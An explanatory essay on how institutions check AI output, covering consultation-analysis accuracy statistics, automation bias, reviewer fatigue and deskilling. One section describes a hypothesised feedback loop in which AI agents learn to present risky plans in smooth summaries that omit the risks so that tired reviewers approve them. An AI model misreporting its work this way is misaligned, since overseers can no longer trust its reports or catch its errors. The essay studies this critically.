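If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and the tool chooses only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The incubator averages F1 across responses, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

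The tool's apparent advantage over the reviewers could come entirely from how they worked. In both the Scottish test and the benefits test, they edited Consult's themes instead of starting from a blank form. Two people who edit the same draft will often stay closer to the draft than to each other. Suppose Consult assigns theme A, one reviewer adds B and another adds C. Each reviewer then scores 0.67 against Consult but only 0.5 against the other, even if both additions were right and Consult missed two themes. If the water reviewers also edited Consult's output, the gap between 0.74 and 0.8 is poor evidence that the tool was more accurate.

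The Department for Transport has a separate tool for the same job. In its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool's sorting had an F1 score of 0.75 against labels that people had chosen without seeing its output, and 0.93 when people corrected its output instead. The two tests used different questions, which may account for some of the difference. The tool also found only about 75% of the themes that people had found unaided.

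In the benefits consultation, Consult scored 0.816 against single reviewers, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. But the two figures come from separate phases of the test, and officials gave more feedback on the themes in between. For responses sent through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In the second phase, its score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI called the findings encouraging and did not explain the rise. Better themes could explain it, but reviewers could also have accepted more of the tool's suggestions.

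The press release also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of water reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match someone and each group had one. A third group of people who independently agreed with each of the other two 55% of the time would match neither in 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of cases, and so would match one or both about 80% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because people tend to agree on the same easy responses. Consult may have done slightly better than a third group of people would have, but by much less than the difference between 83% and 55%.

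### What 22 hours of checking can find

Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is less than 1.6 seconds each, so nobody could have read them all. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says reviewers compared the tool's output with their own judgement on a sample. The median check took 23 seconds in the Scottish test and 19 in the benefits test. At those rates, 22 hours would cover roughly 3,400 to 4,200 answers, and somewhat fewer in practice, because long answers take much longer than the median.

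A sample of 3,500 is large enough to estimate how often the tool makes ordinary mistakes. If it mislabelled 20% of responses, the estimate would normally be within about 1.5 percentage points of the truth. But the same sample would probably miss the switched-off alarm. Each of the five workers' responses would have a 7% chance of being included, so there is about a 70% chance (0.93⁵) that reviewers would see none of them. If one was included, a reviewer would still have to recognise its importance in about 20 seconds, while thinking about which boxes to tick.

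The average F1 score would not reveal the problem either, because even if Consult got all five responses completely wrong, the average over 50,000 would fall by at most 0.0001. When the incubator checked the ranking of themes in the benefits consultation, it left out any theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned, reasoning that rare themes have less effect on the overall interpretation. That is sensible for measuring opinion, but the water review was a call for evidence, and five people who know about a dangerous fault can matter more than thousands who want lower bills.

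Many water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long submissions that did not follow the questionnaire, and the commission had policy experts analyse these individually instead of relying on Consult. This is an important safeguard, because these organisations probably hold much of the technical evidence. About 96% of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns, and only 1,605 came through the official website. The commission considered two of the campaigns separately because they did not fit the questionnaire. But a worker who filled in the web form would have had less chance of a careful reading than an organisation that sent a long document.

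Designers can also build tools to look for rare points. The transport department's tool lists these separately from the main themes, under the name "golden insights". Its makers recommend that people spend their time checking the list of themes against a random sample of responses, and they have a method for choosing a sample large enough to give about 95% confidence that no main theme is missing. A random sample cannot give the same confidence about rare points, so the department relies mostly on the model to find them.

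For small consultations, officials can still read every response. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* records 800 responses, all reviewed both by hand and with AI. But in May 2025, the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that the AI tool Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each response, although they would always review the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. For now the tool is in limited use. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a notice from July, describes a waiting list for departments and a full rollout across government planned for 2027.

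### How many people open the sources

Members of the public who get news from a chatbot usually have no colleague to check a sample for them, so their main protection is to open the sources or follow the news elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 17% of the youngest adults do. Even more people read AI summaries of some kind, because search engines now show them too.

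In the 27 countries and territories where the institute asked, 4% of survey respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents in those places do use them, so roughly four in nine users say they click through regularly. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The answers are also self-reported, and people may claim to check more than they do.

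The corresponding figures of 19% for search engines and 17% for social media are also shares of everyone. Many more people get news in those ways, so the figures do not show that chatbot users are less careful. People who click through from a chatbot are more likely than those who click through from search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. But a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is, and the chatbot's judgment may itself be wrong.

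Clicking through to a source can expose a false citation, but it will not lead anyone to a story the chatbot never mentioned. To find those stories, people need other sources of news, and nearly all of them currently have some. Only 1% call AI their main source, and the heaviest news consumers are the most likely to use chatbots for news (18%, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day). The people who now read AI answers are therefore better able than most to notice what is missing. That could change if people who follow little other news start to rely on chatbots.

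### Whether AI summaries differ from older ones

Ministers have always relied on briefings from officials instead of reading 50,000 letters themselves. The officials rely on statistics and on reports from contractors, and all of these leave things out. An official who summarises a consultation may be tired, favour a policy, or misunderstand the responses. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, two reviewers disagreed about the exact themes of a response 40% of the time. The Department for Transport notes that people sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas its tool processes every one. The tool is an improvement for a worker whose letter would have been left out of the sample.

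This is a good argument against comparing AI summaries with a perfect reader who never existed, but it is weaker where AI replaces people who did read the evidence. At £240 a time, officials can afford to use AI to summarise material they used to read themselves, such as asylum interviews, where a single sentence may decide the case. With an old-fashioned briefing, a minister could also ask someone who had read the file whether anything odd had turned up, and that person might remember the alarm even if it had not fitted any heading. If officials adopt Consult and read only samples, there may be no such person to ask.

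Summaries also become more uniform. A tool that handles most of the government's 500 or so consultations a year could overlook the same kind of thing in all of them, whereas different officials and contractors overlook different things. The problem would spread further if other institutions used the same model. But Scottish officials thought Consult made the analysis more consistent and less dependent on each analyst's preconceptions. Once someone finds a uniform fault, they can also fix it everywhere more easily, as the incubator did when it gave officials the long list of themes.

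AI makes summaries easier to trace to their sources in some ways and harder in others. Consult records the themes it assigned to each response, so an official can check them later, which is often impossible with the judgements of a contractor who has moved on. But if she asks a language model what it left out and why, its new answer may not describe how it produced the summary. She has to read the original responses, and people outside government can do that only if they have access to them. After the water review, the government told Parliament that the commission would decide whether to publish the submissions, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. Until the commission publishes them, a worker who cannot find the alarm in the summary cannot tell whether his response was misread, merged into a broader theme, or never seen.

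## Approving decisions that an AI has prepared

Some AI systems summarise the evidence and also recommend a decision. A person then approves or rejects each recommendation, and the institution relies on that person to catch the mistakes. Suppose an officer in a benefits department receives 120 recommendations a day and needs 15 minutes to read a file properly. In an eight-hour day she can read 32 files. She has to decide the other 88 on some weaker basis, such as a glance at the AI's reasons or her general opinion of the system.

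### Why approving is easier than checking

More time would solve only part of the problem. Endsley noted that people tend to start from a machine's recommendation, an effect called anchoring. An officer who sees "refuse, undeclared income" will look through the bank statements for income. When she finds a £900 deposit, she may stop there without wondering whether it was a loan from the claimant's sister.

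She will probably also check less after a long run of correct recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Knowing the product well does not prevent this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Tesla's then president, who tried out the company's Autopilot in 2016, weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote, explaining that he had been busy with emails and calls.

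Rejecting a recommendation also tends to take the officer more work than approving it, and to expose her to more blame. Approval may take one click, but to reject a recommendation she may have to write down her reasons, work out the right answer herself and explain to a manager why she is behind. If she wrongly overrides the system, the mistake is hers alone, whereas she can partly blame the system and whoever bought it if she approves a bad recommendation.

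These pressures are stronger when people supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and occasionally stop to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It cites research on experienced software developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save a lot of time and are usually right, but tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on published research and 14 expert interviews and reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that as agents prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically, lose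 track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This evidence is informed testimony and does not measure how fast or how often the shift happens.

Text from a language model is harder to approve or reject than a single score. It can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A draft refusal letter might have nine sound paragraphs and a tenth that cites a rule that does not exist. Professionals also miss such errors. In one American court, lawyers filed a brief that cited six invented cases.

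### How trust outgrows the evidence

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence justifies. The gap grows because every satisfactory result encourages more reliance, while serious failures are too rare to correct it.

Suppose the benefits officer's system is wrong once in 200 cases, so three of her 600 cases each week contain an error. If she reads about a quarter of the files closely, she will find an error in most weeks. If seeing so few errors convinces her that the system is good and she cuts her close reading to one file in 20, she will find an error about once every seven weeks. The system will then look several times more reliable to her, even though it hasn't improved, which gives her a reason to read even less.

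Even a run of careful checks is weaker evidence of a system's accuracy than it seems. A system that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right. If those cases were routine renewals, they also provide little evidence of how the system will handle a claimant with a foreign pension.

Checking a reliable system less can be sensible, because an officer who scrutinised it as closely as an unreliable one would waste time that other claimants need. The debt consists only of reliance beyond what the evidence supports, so calculating it requires an independent estimate of the system's accuracy. Approval rates cannot provide that estimate, because a high rate could mean either that the system is good or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Kasneci and Kasneci illustrate their idea with a graph in which reliance increasingly exceeds what the evidence warrants,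 but the curves are schematic rather than measured.

### What experiments have found

The largest experiment on AI advice in national security tested members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

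People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the figures count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5.

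Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

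This is encouraging evidence that some reviewers can resist bad advice, but it does not establish that military training is the reason. The cadets were volunteers from one country who took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. But practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill may not explain the gap either.

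The same study probably far overstates how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. It reports a rate of about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The researchers counted 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the total seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the same answer as the AI and had nothing to change. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though they usually knew the answer themselves.

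Studies of civilian decisions have found less automation bias than the warnings suggest. In two Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and a later version with civil servants also found no automation bias. However, this design tests only whether people defer to algorithms more than to experts, so participants could have trusted both too much. In the second of the original two experiments, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

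Officials may also use AI advice mainly when they already agree with it. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. Such officials would gain little from the system, because they would ignore its corrections and become more certain of any mistakes it shared. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials about algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Interviews are a weak test of deference, since few officials would say that they simply approve what a tool recommends, and people influenced by an initial suggestion usually don't notice its effect.

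Reviewers in these studies followed some bad advice and ignored some good advice, in proportions that depended on who they were and what they already believed. These results do not support the idea that people generally obey machines. However, none of the experiments reproduced the conditions most likely to wear a reviewer down, which are thousands of cases, months of good results and a daily target. Ten rounds of aircraft spotting, for example, cannot show how an officer handles a file after reviewing thousands of others.

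### How organisations set the default

An organisation's rules and training can make its reviewers more or less trusting. The case studies by Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, or leave the decision to a person.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the crews' training relied on rote drills rather than judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the target it proposed.

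The Navy gave people a larger role. Several trained sailors took part in identifying each aircraft, and a manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and expected an attack. It is unclear whether they distrusted the system or, under that stress, never took in what it showed.

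Two weapons and a handful of accidents are too little evidence to establish which policy is safer. They do show that a person's confirmation may add nothing if the organisation has trained that person to confirm, and that being sceptical of a machine does not prevent people from misreading it. Civilian institutions can also get into the habit of accepting what a machine reports. The British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, which was not AI, and its managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of the people who ran its branches were thieves than that the software was wrong. 736 of those people were wrongly prosecuted.

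The shortest reported approval times come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. He said he used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military said its analysts had to examine every target independently. In their study of cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the reports of seconds-long approvals "likely incorrect", citing a later investigation by the *Washington Post*. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

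Both accounts could be partly true, because commanders can set a low standard that officers then apply quickly. Kahn and colleagues give no approval times, and one officer's recollection cannot establish what was typical. Until records of how long officers spent on each target are public, the 20-second figure is best treated as a disputed allegation. The claim that AI lets far fewer people process targets is less disputed. According to the same study, a US Army unit used 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting operation that had used more than 2,000. This saves labor, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong.

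### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that tired reviewers could make the AI worse. Developers train many language models on human feedback and often judge agents by whether users accept the results. If an agent presents a plan in a short, confident summary, a tired reviewer may approve it without reading the details. If the developer records that approval as a success, training will make the agent more likely to write such summaries. Later reviewers then have less to read and fewer reasons to object, so careless approval becomes more common. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer rewards approval as a proxy for good work.

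In a made-up example, an agent can present a risky plan candidly, with the risk near the top, or smoothly, with the risk left out. Reviewers approve the candid version 80% of the time, whether they are tired or alert. Alert reviewers usually spot the omission in the smooth version and approve it only 50% of the time, but tired reviewers approve it 95% of the time. Training on approvals alone would favour the smooth version only if more than two-thirds of reviews came from tired people.

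Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and do not test it. They cite evidence for parts of it, from research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But a developer can also reward an agent for results that do not depend on a reviewer's mood, such as whether the code still works a month later. A department that forbids its supplier to train on its data would not contribute to the loop, though it might still buy a model that other people's approvals had shaped. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use AI feedback in place of human feedback. This would weaken the loop, but it would also remove a source of correction when the humans are alert. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident and easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue.

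### When a human check makes decisions more accurate

Some evidence suggests that institutions would often do better without the human reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

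On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

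Giving AI advice to staff who now decide unaided will probably help. But if a department already has an AI system that is better than its staff, asking them to approve each decision may do harm. Comparing staff and AI together with the better of the two alone sets a high bar, since a department has to choose before it knows which will do better. The experiments also mostly counted errors without measuring how much damage each would do.

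Good AI makes a reviewer's job harder. A reviewer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also add errors by overturning correct decisions. Suppose she corrects half of the mistakes but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases.

| AI errors before review | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
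| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

When the AI makes 100 errors, her review reduces the total by about a third. When it makes 40, her review barely changes the total, and when it makes 10, she more than doubles it, even though she is just as skilled and careful. The real result could be worse, because better systems probably stop making obvious mistakes first, and she may catch fewer than half of the mistakes that remain.

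A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if some errors matter much more than others. If wrongly refusing a disabled claimant does 20 times as much harm as wrongly paying someone, a department might want her to review only the refusals. There she can correct the more harmful mistakes, and any she makes herself will be wrongful payments, which do much less harm. She is also useful if she knows something the AI does not, for example because she has spoken to the claimant. And if she notices that the system has started making a new kind of mistake and gets someone to stop it, she prevents errors in cases she never sees. Without any of these advantages, a reviewer who reads the same file less skilfully than the AI will not, on average, make the decisions more accurate by approving them.

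### When it adds only accountability

Even then, an institution may want a person to answer for the decision. Someone has to explain a refusal to the claimant, defend it at a hearing and admit the mistake if it was wrong. An officer can do this even if she is no better than the AI at judging claims, as long as she can see the evidence, understand the reasons and decline to sign.

In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that such policies can do harm by giving a false sense of security and legitimising flawed systems. For example, a department that could not defend letting a poor algorithm refuse benefits by itself can adopt it by giving an officer the final say. If she approves nearly everything, the algorithm is in effect making the decisions,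 but the department and the supplier can both blame her when one goes wrong. Green wanted agencies that plan to adopt an algorithm to first justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The experiments suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms well. The cadets rarely followed wrong advice, and the people who classified birds improved on a fairly good AI system by 17 percentage points. But Green's point about legitimacy still applies whenever an institution offers a reviewer as a reason to trust a system without ever having tested whether she catches errors. It is hard to know how often a reviewer's presence has persuaded a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without her.

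As AI systems overtake the people who review them, more approvals will add accountability at most, and a department that still presents them as a check on accuracy will be misleading the public. This strengthens Green's case. But the case is weaker if the system is very good, because a false assurance of review can then hide less harm. The dangerous case is a system that is good enough for its reviewers to stop reading but still wrong often enough to hurt people. An officer with four minutes for each file and no time to open the evidence cannot prevent that harm or honestly explain the decision, so her signature only gives the department someone to blame.

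## Losing the skills needed to check the AI

Even with an hour for each file, the benefits officer could catch a mistake only if she knew what a good decision looked like. People learn this largely by making decisions themselves, and an AI system that prepares the decisions takes away that practice. This can lead to deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead.

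Experienced staff can get out of practice, and people who join after the AI arrives may never learn to work without it. An organisation can also lose the ability to work without AI as the people who know how leave, even if they keep their skills until then.

### Experts who get out of practice

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that adopted such software in late 2021. The clinics then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after adoption. Doctors found at least one adenoma in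 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

These doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. AI may also have had little to do with the decline. The clinics examined nearly twice as many patients in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took people from the waiting list instead. Doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as would be expected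 if those high rates were partly luck.

Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had suggested that such software raises detection by about eight points, so if only the doctors' unaided skill had changed, the aided rate should have been above 28.4%. Both the aided and unaided rates could have fallen because the doctors were rushed, saw a different mix of patients, or had stopped looking as hard even with the software on. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% may also be due to chance.

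*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly from the first phase to the last.

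Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any slackness among the Norwegians may have worn off. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points. These doctors had also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss.

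Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital for three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* and found that doctors' detection rate without the software did not decline. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, doctors' overall detection rate could hold steady while they missed more of the growths that matter.

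*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Hospitals therefore have reason to watch for the problem, but nobody has yet shown a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors.

### Newcomers who never learn

Evidence about learning is stronger, because researchers can decide at random who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

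The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and had to work out the causes themselves, which is probably how they learned to find faults. The participants were new to the library, but more than half had at least seven years' programming experience. They also had little reason to learn the library, since they earned a flat fee. Nobody tested them again a month later.

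Follow-up work suggests that the problem persists with more capable tools. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that students given coding agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant, could finish tasks without understanding the code.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on much simpler work. In the second experiment, 585 people did fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. That half then lost the assistant without warning and got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers got 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the assistant. People chose how to use it, so the type of person may explain part of that difference.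 A quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions, so it's more likely that the people who did worse had missed some practice or got used to not trying. With no reward for right answers, they had little reason to start trying again.

All these experiments measured what people could do, whereas other research often relies on what people say about themselves. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which people who use AI at work report putting less effort into thinking, but people use AI partly to save effort, and saving it doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability. Self-reports can still be informative. In the Trio experiment, the group without AI correctly reported that they had learned more.

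A 2025 brain-recording study of people writing essays warrants even more caution. Mitchell and colleagues cite it as initial evidence that people who write with a language model have weaker connectivity between parts of the brain, but Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples. Someone who lets a chatbot write half of an essay may also show less brain activity because she is doing less. To show that she had lost a skill, researchers would have to test her writing without help.

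### Whether AI can teach the skill instead

An AI system that takes away people's practice at a skill can also teach it, patiently and at any hour. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser et al., 2026) combined experiments on programmers and found no significant effect on learning. The average effect was 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with a small harm or a useful benefit. The average could also hide differences between tools that teach well and tools that teach badly.

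The tool's design does seem to matter. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 54 people learned to code with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor that would not give complete solutions, or with the same kind of tutor plus a workbench for running and correcting their own code. The workbench group improved most, whether they started with low or high scores. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the researchers were testing their own product.

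How people use an ordinary assistant seems to matter too. In the Trio experiment, seven programmers asked the AI only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes to do the tasks. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. The groups are tiny, and more curious programmers may have asked better questions. But if the pattern holds, learning the library took the first group only a few extra minutes.

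People under pressure will often take an AI's answer instead of working it out themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. A department that buys an assistant to clear its files faster has made help as easy to get as it can, and has little reason to choose one that withholds answers. AI can teach, but an office can't assume that its staff are learning just because they use it.

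### How an organisation forgets

The clearest case is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm used software for seven years to track clients' fixed assets, such as machinery, which lose value over time. The work is difficult because the accounts and the tax forms can treat that loss differently, and small mismatches can build up for years before anyone tries to trace them. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, its accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the job by hand and had to relearn it by doing it. Rinta-Kahila told iTnews' *AI and skillsets* that this caused major problems for clients.

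The software in this case was not modern AI, and it had not failed. The researchers relied on 25 interviews with 16 people and did not test anyone's skill. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling, though the extra work may have caused some of their difficulty. Still, the firm had to retrain people in something they had once known.

Nobody had noticed for seven years because the accounts kept coming out properly. While the software works, an office produces the same output at the same cost whether or not its staff could do the work themselves. In an earlier paper on the firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) called this unnoticed loss of skill "latent deskilling". It is worse when the staff are also supposed to check the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the accountants had become less attentive to how they assessed its output and to maintaining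 their own competence, so the people best placed to report the problem were losing the ability to see it.

The first years of an AI system can be especially misleading because the reviewers learned the job without it. If they catch its mistakes, managers may conclude that human review works. Their successors may be less able to catch mistakes, but they will have the same job title and perhaps the same approval rate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI adoption make it much easier to see people using skills they already have than whether the next generation is forming them. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale, which would be hard to detect with such data. The accounting case doesn't show how common the problem is either, because the researchers found it by accident while studying something else, and they note that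 firms are reluctant to reveal this kind of loss.

Suppose a unit has 20 experts who each decide 600 cases a year, or 12,000 in all. It adopts an AI system and stops training replacements, and 10% of the remaining experts leave each year. After ten years, about seven are left (20 × 0.9¹⁰). Suppose also that the work has ten specialities, such as foreign pensions, each known by two of the original experts.

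| Years without training | Experts left | Share of cases they could decide by hand | Specialities with no expert left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 12 | 59% | 2 of 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 35% | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 8 of 10 |

If the AI system fails and the unit has to work by hand, it needs all 20 experts. With only seven, its backlog would grow by 650 cases a month. An audit needs far fewer people. One expert working full time could decide 600 cases a year, a 5% sample, from the original files without seeing the AI's answers, and then compare the results. Seven experts therefore look like plenty for an audit.

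But in about four of the ten specialities, nobody left would recognise a wrong answer. The audit would still produce an error rate for the foreign pensions, and that rate might look fine. The seven may also have lost their expertise if none of them has decided a case unaided for ten years, so the unit would need to schedule some unaided cases for them.

Recovery also gets slower as the number of experts falls. If each expert can train two newcomers in two years, seven experts can bring the unit back to about 20 in two years. Two experts would need about four years, even if nobody left and newcomers could teach as soon as they qualified. To hold the number at seven, the unit would have to train only about two people every three years. This costs much less than rebuilding, but a manager has to pay for it every year while the AI is working well and the trainees seem to have nothing to do.

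### Skills an institution can afford to lose

Most people have lost some speed at mental arithmetic, and few would give up calculators to get it back. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation, and that the danger is holding workers accountable for tasks they no longer understand. Maintaining every old skill would cost money that could otherwise go to patients or claimants.

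Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing mental arithmetic is tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow, and errors usually do little harm. They argue that language models are different because they are less reliable and because people use them for reading, writing and judgement, which people also need to tell whether the model is wrong. The reliability argument weakens as models improve, and may no longer hold for some tasks. The argument about judgement depends less on the error rate, because someone still needs judgement to measure it.

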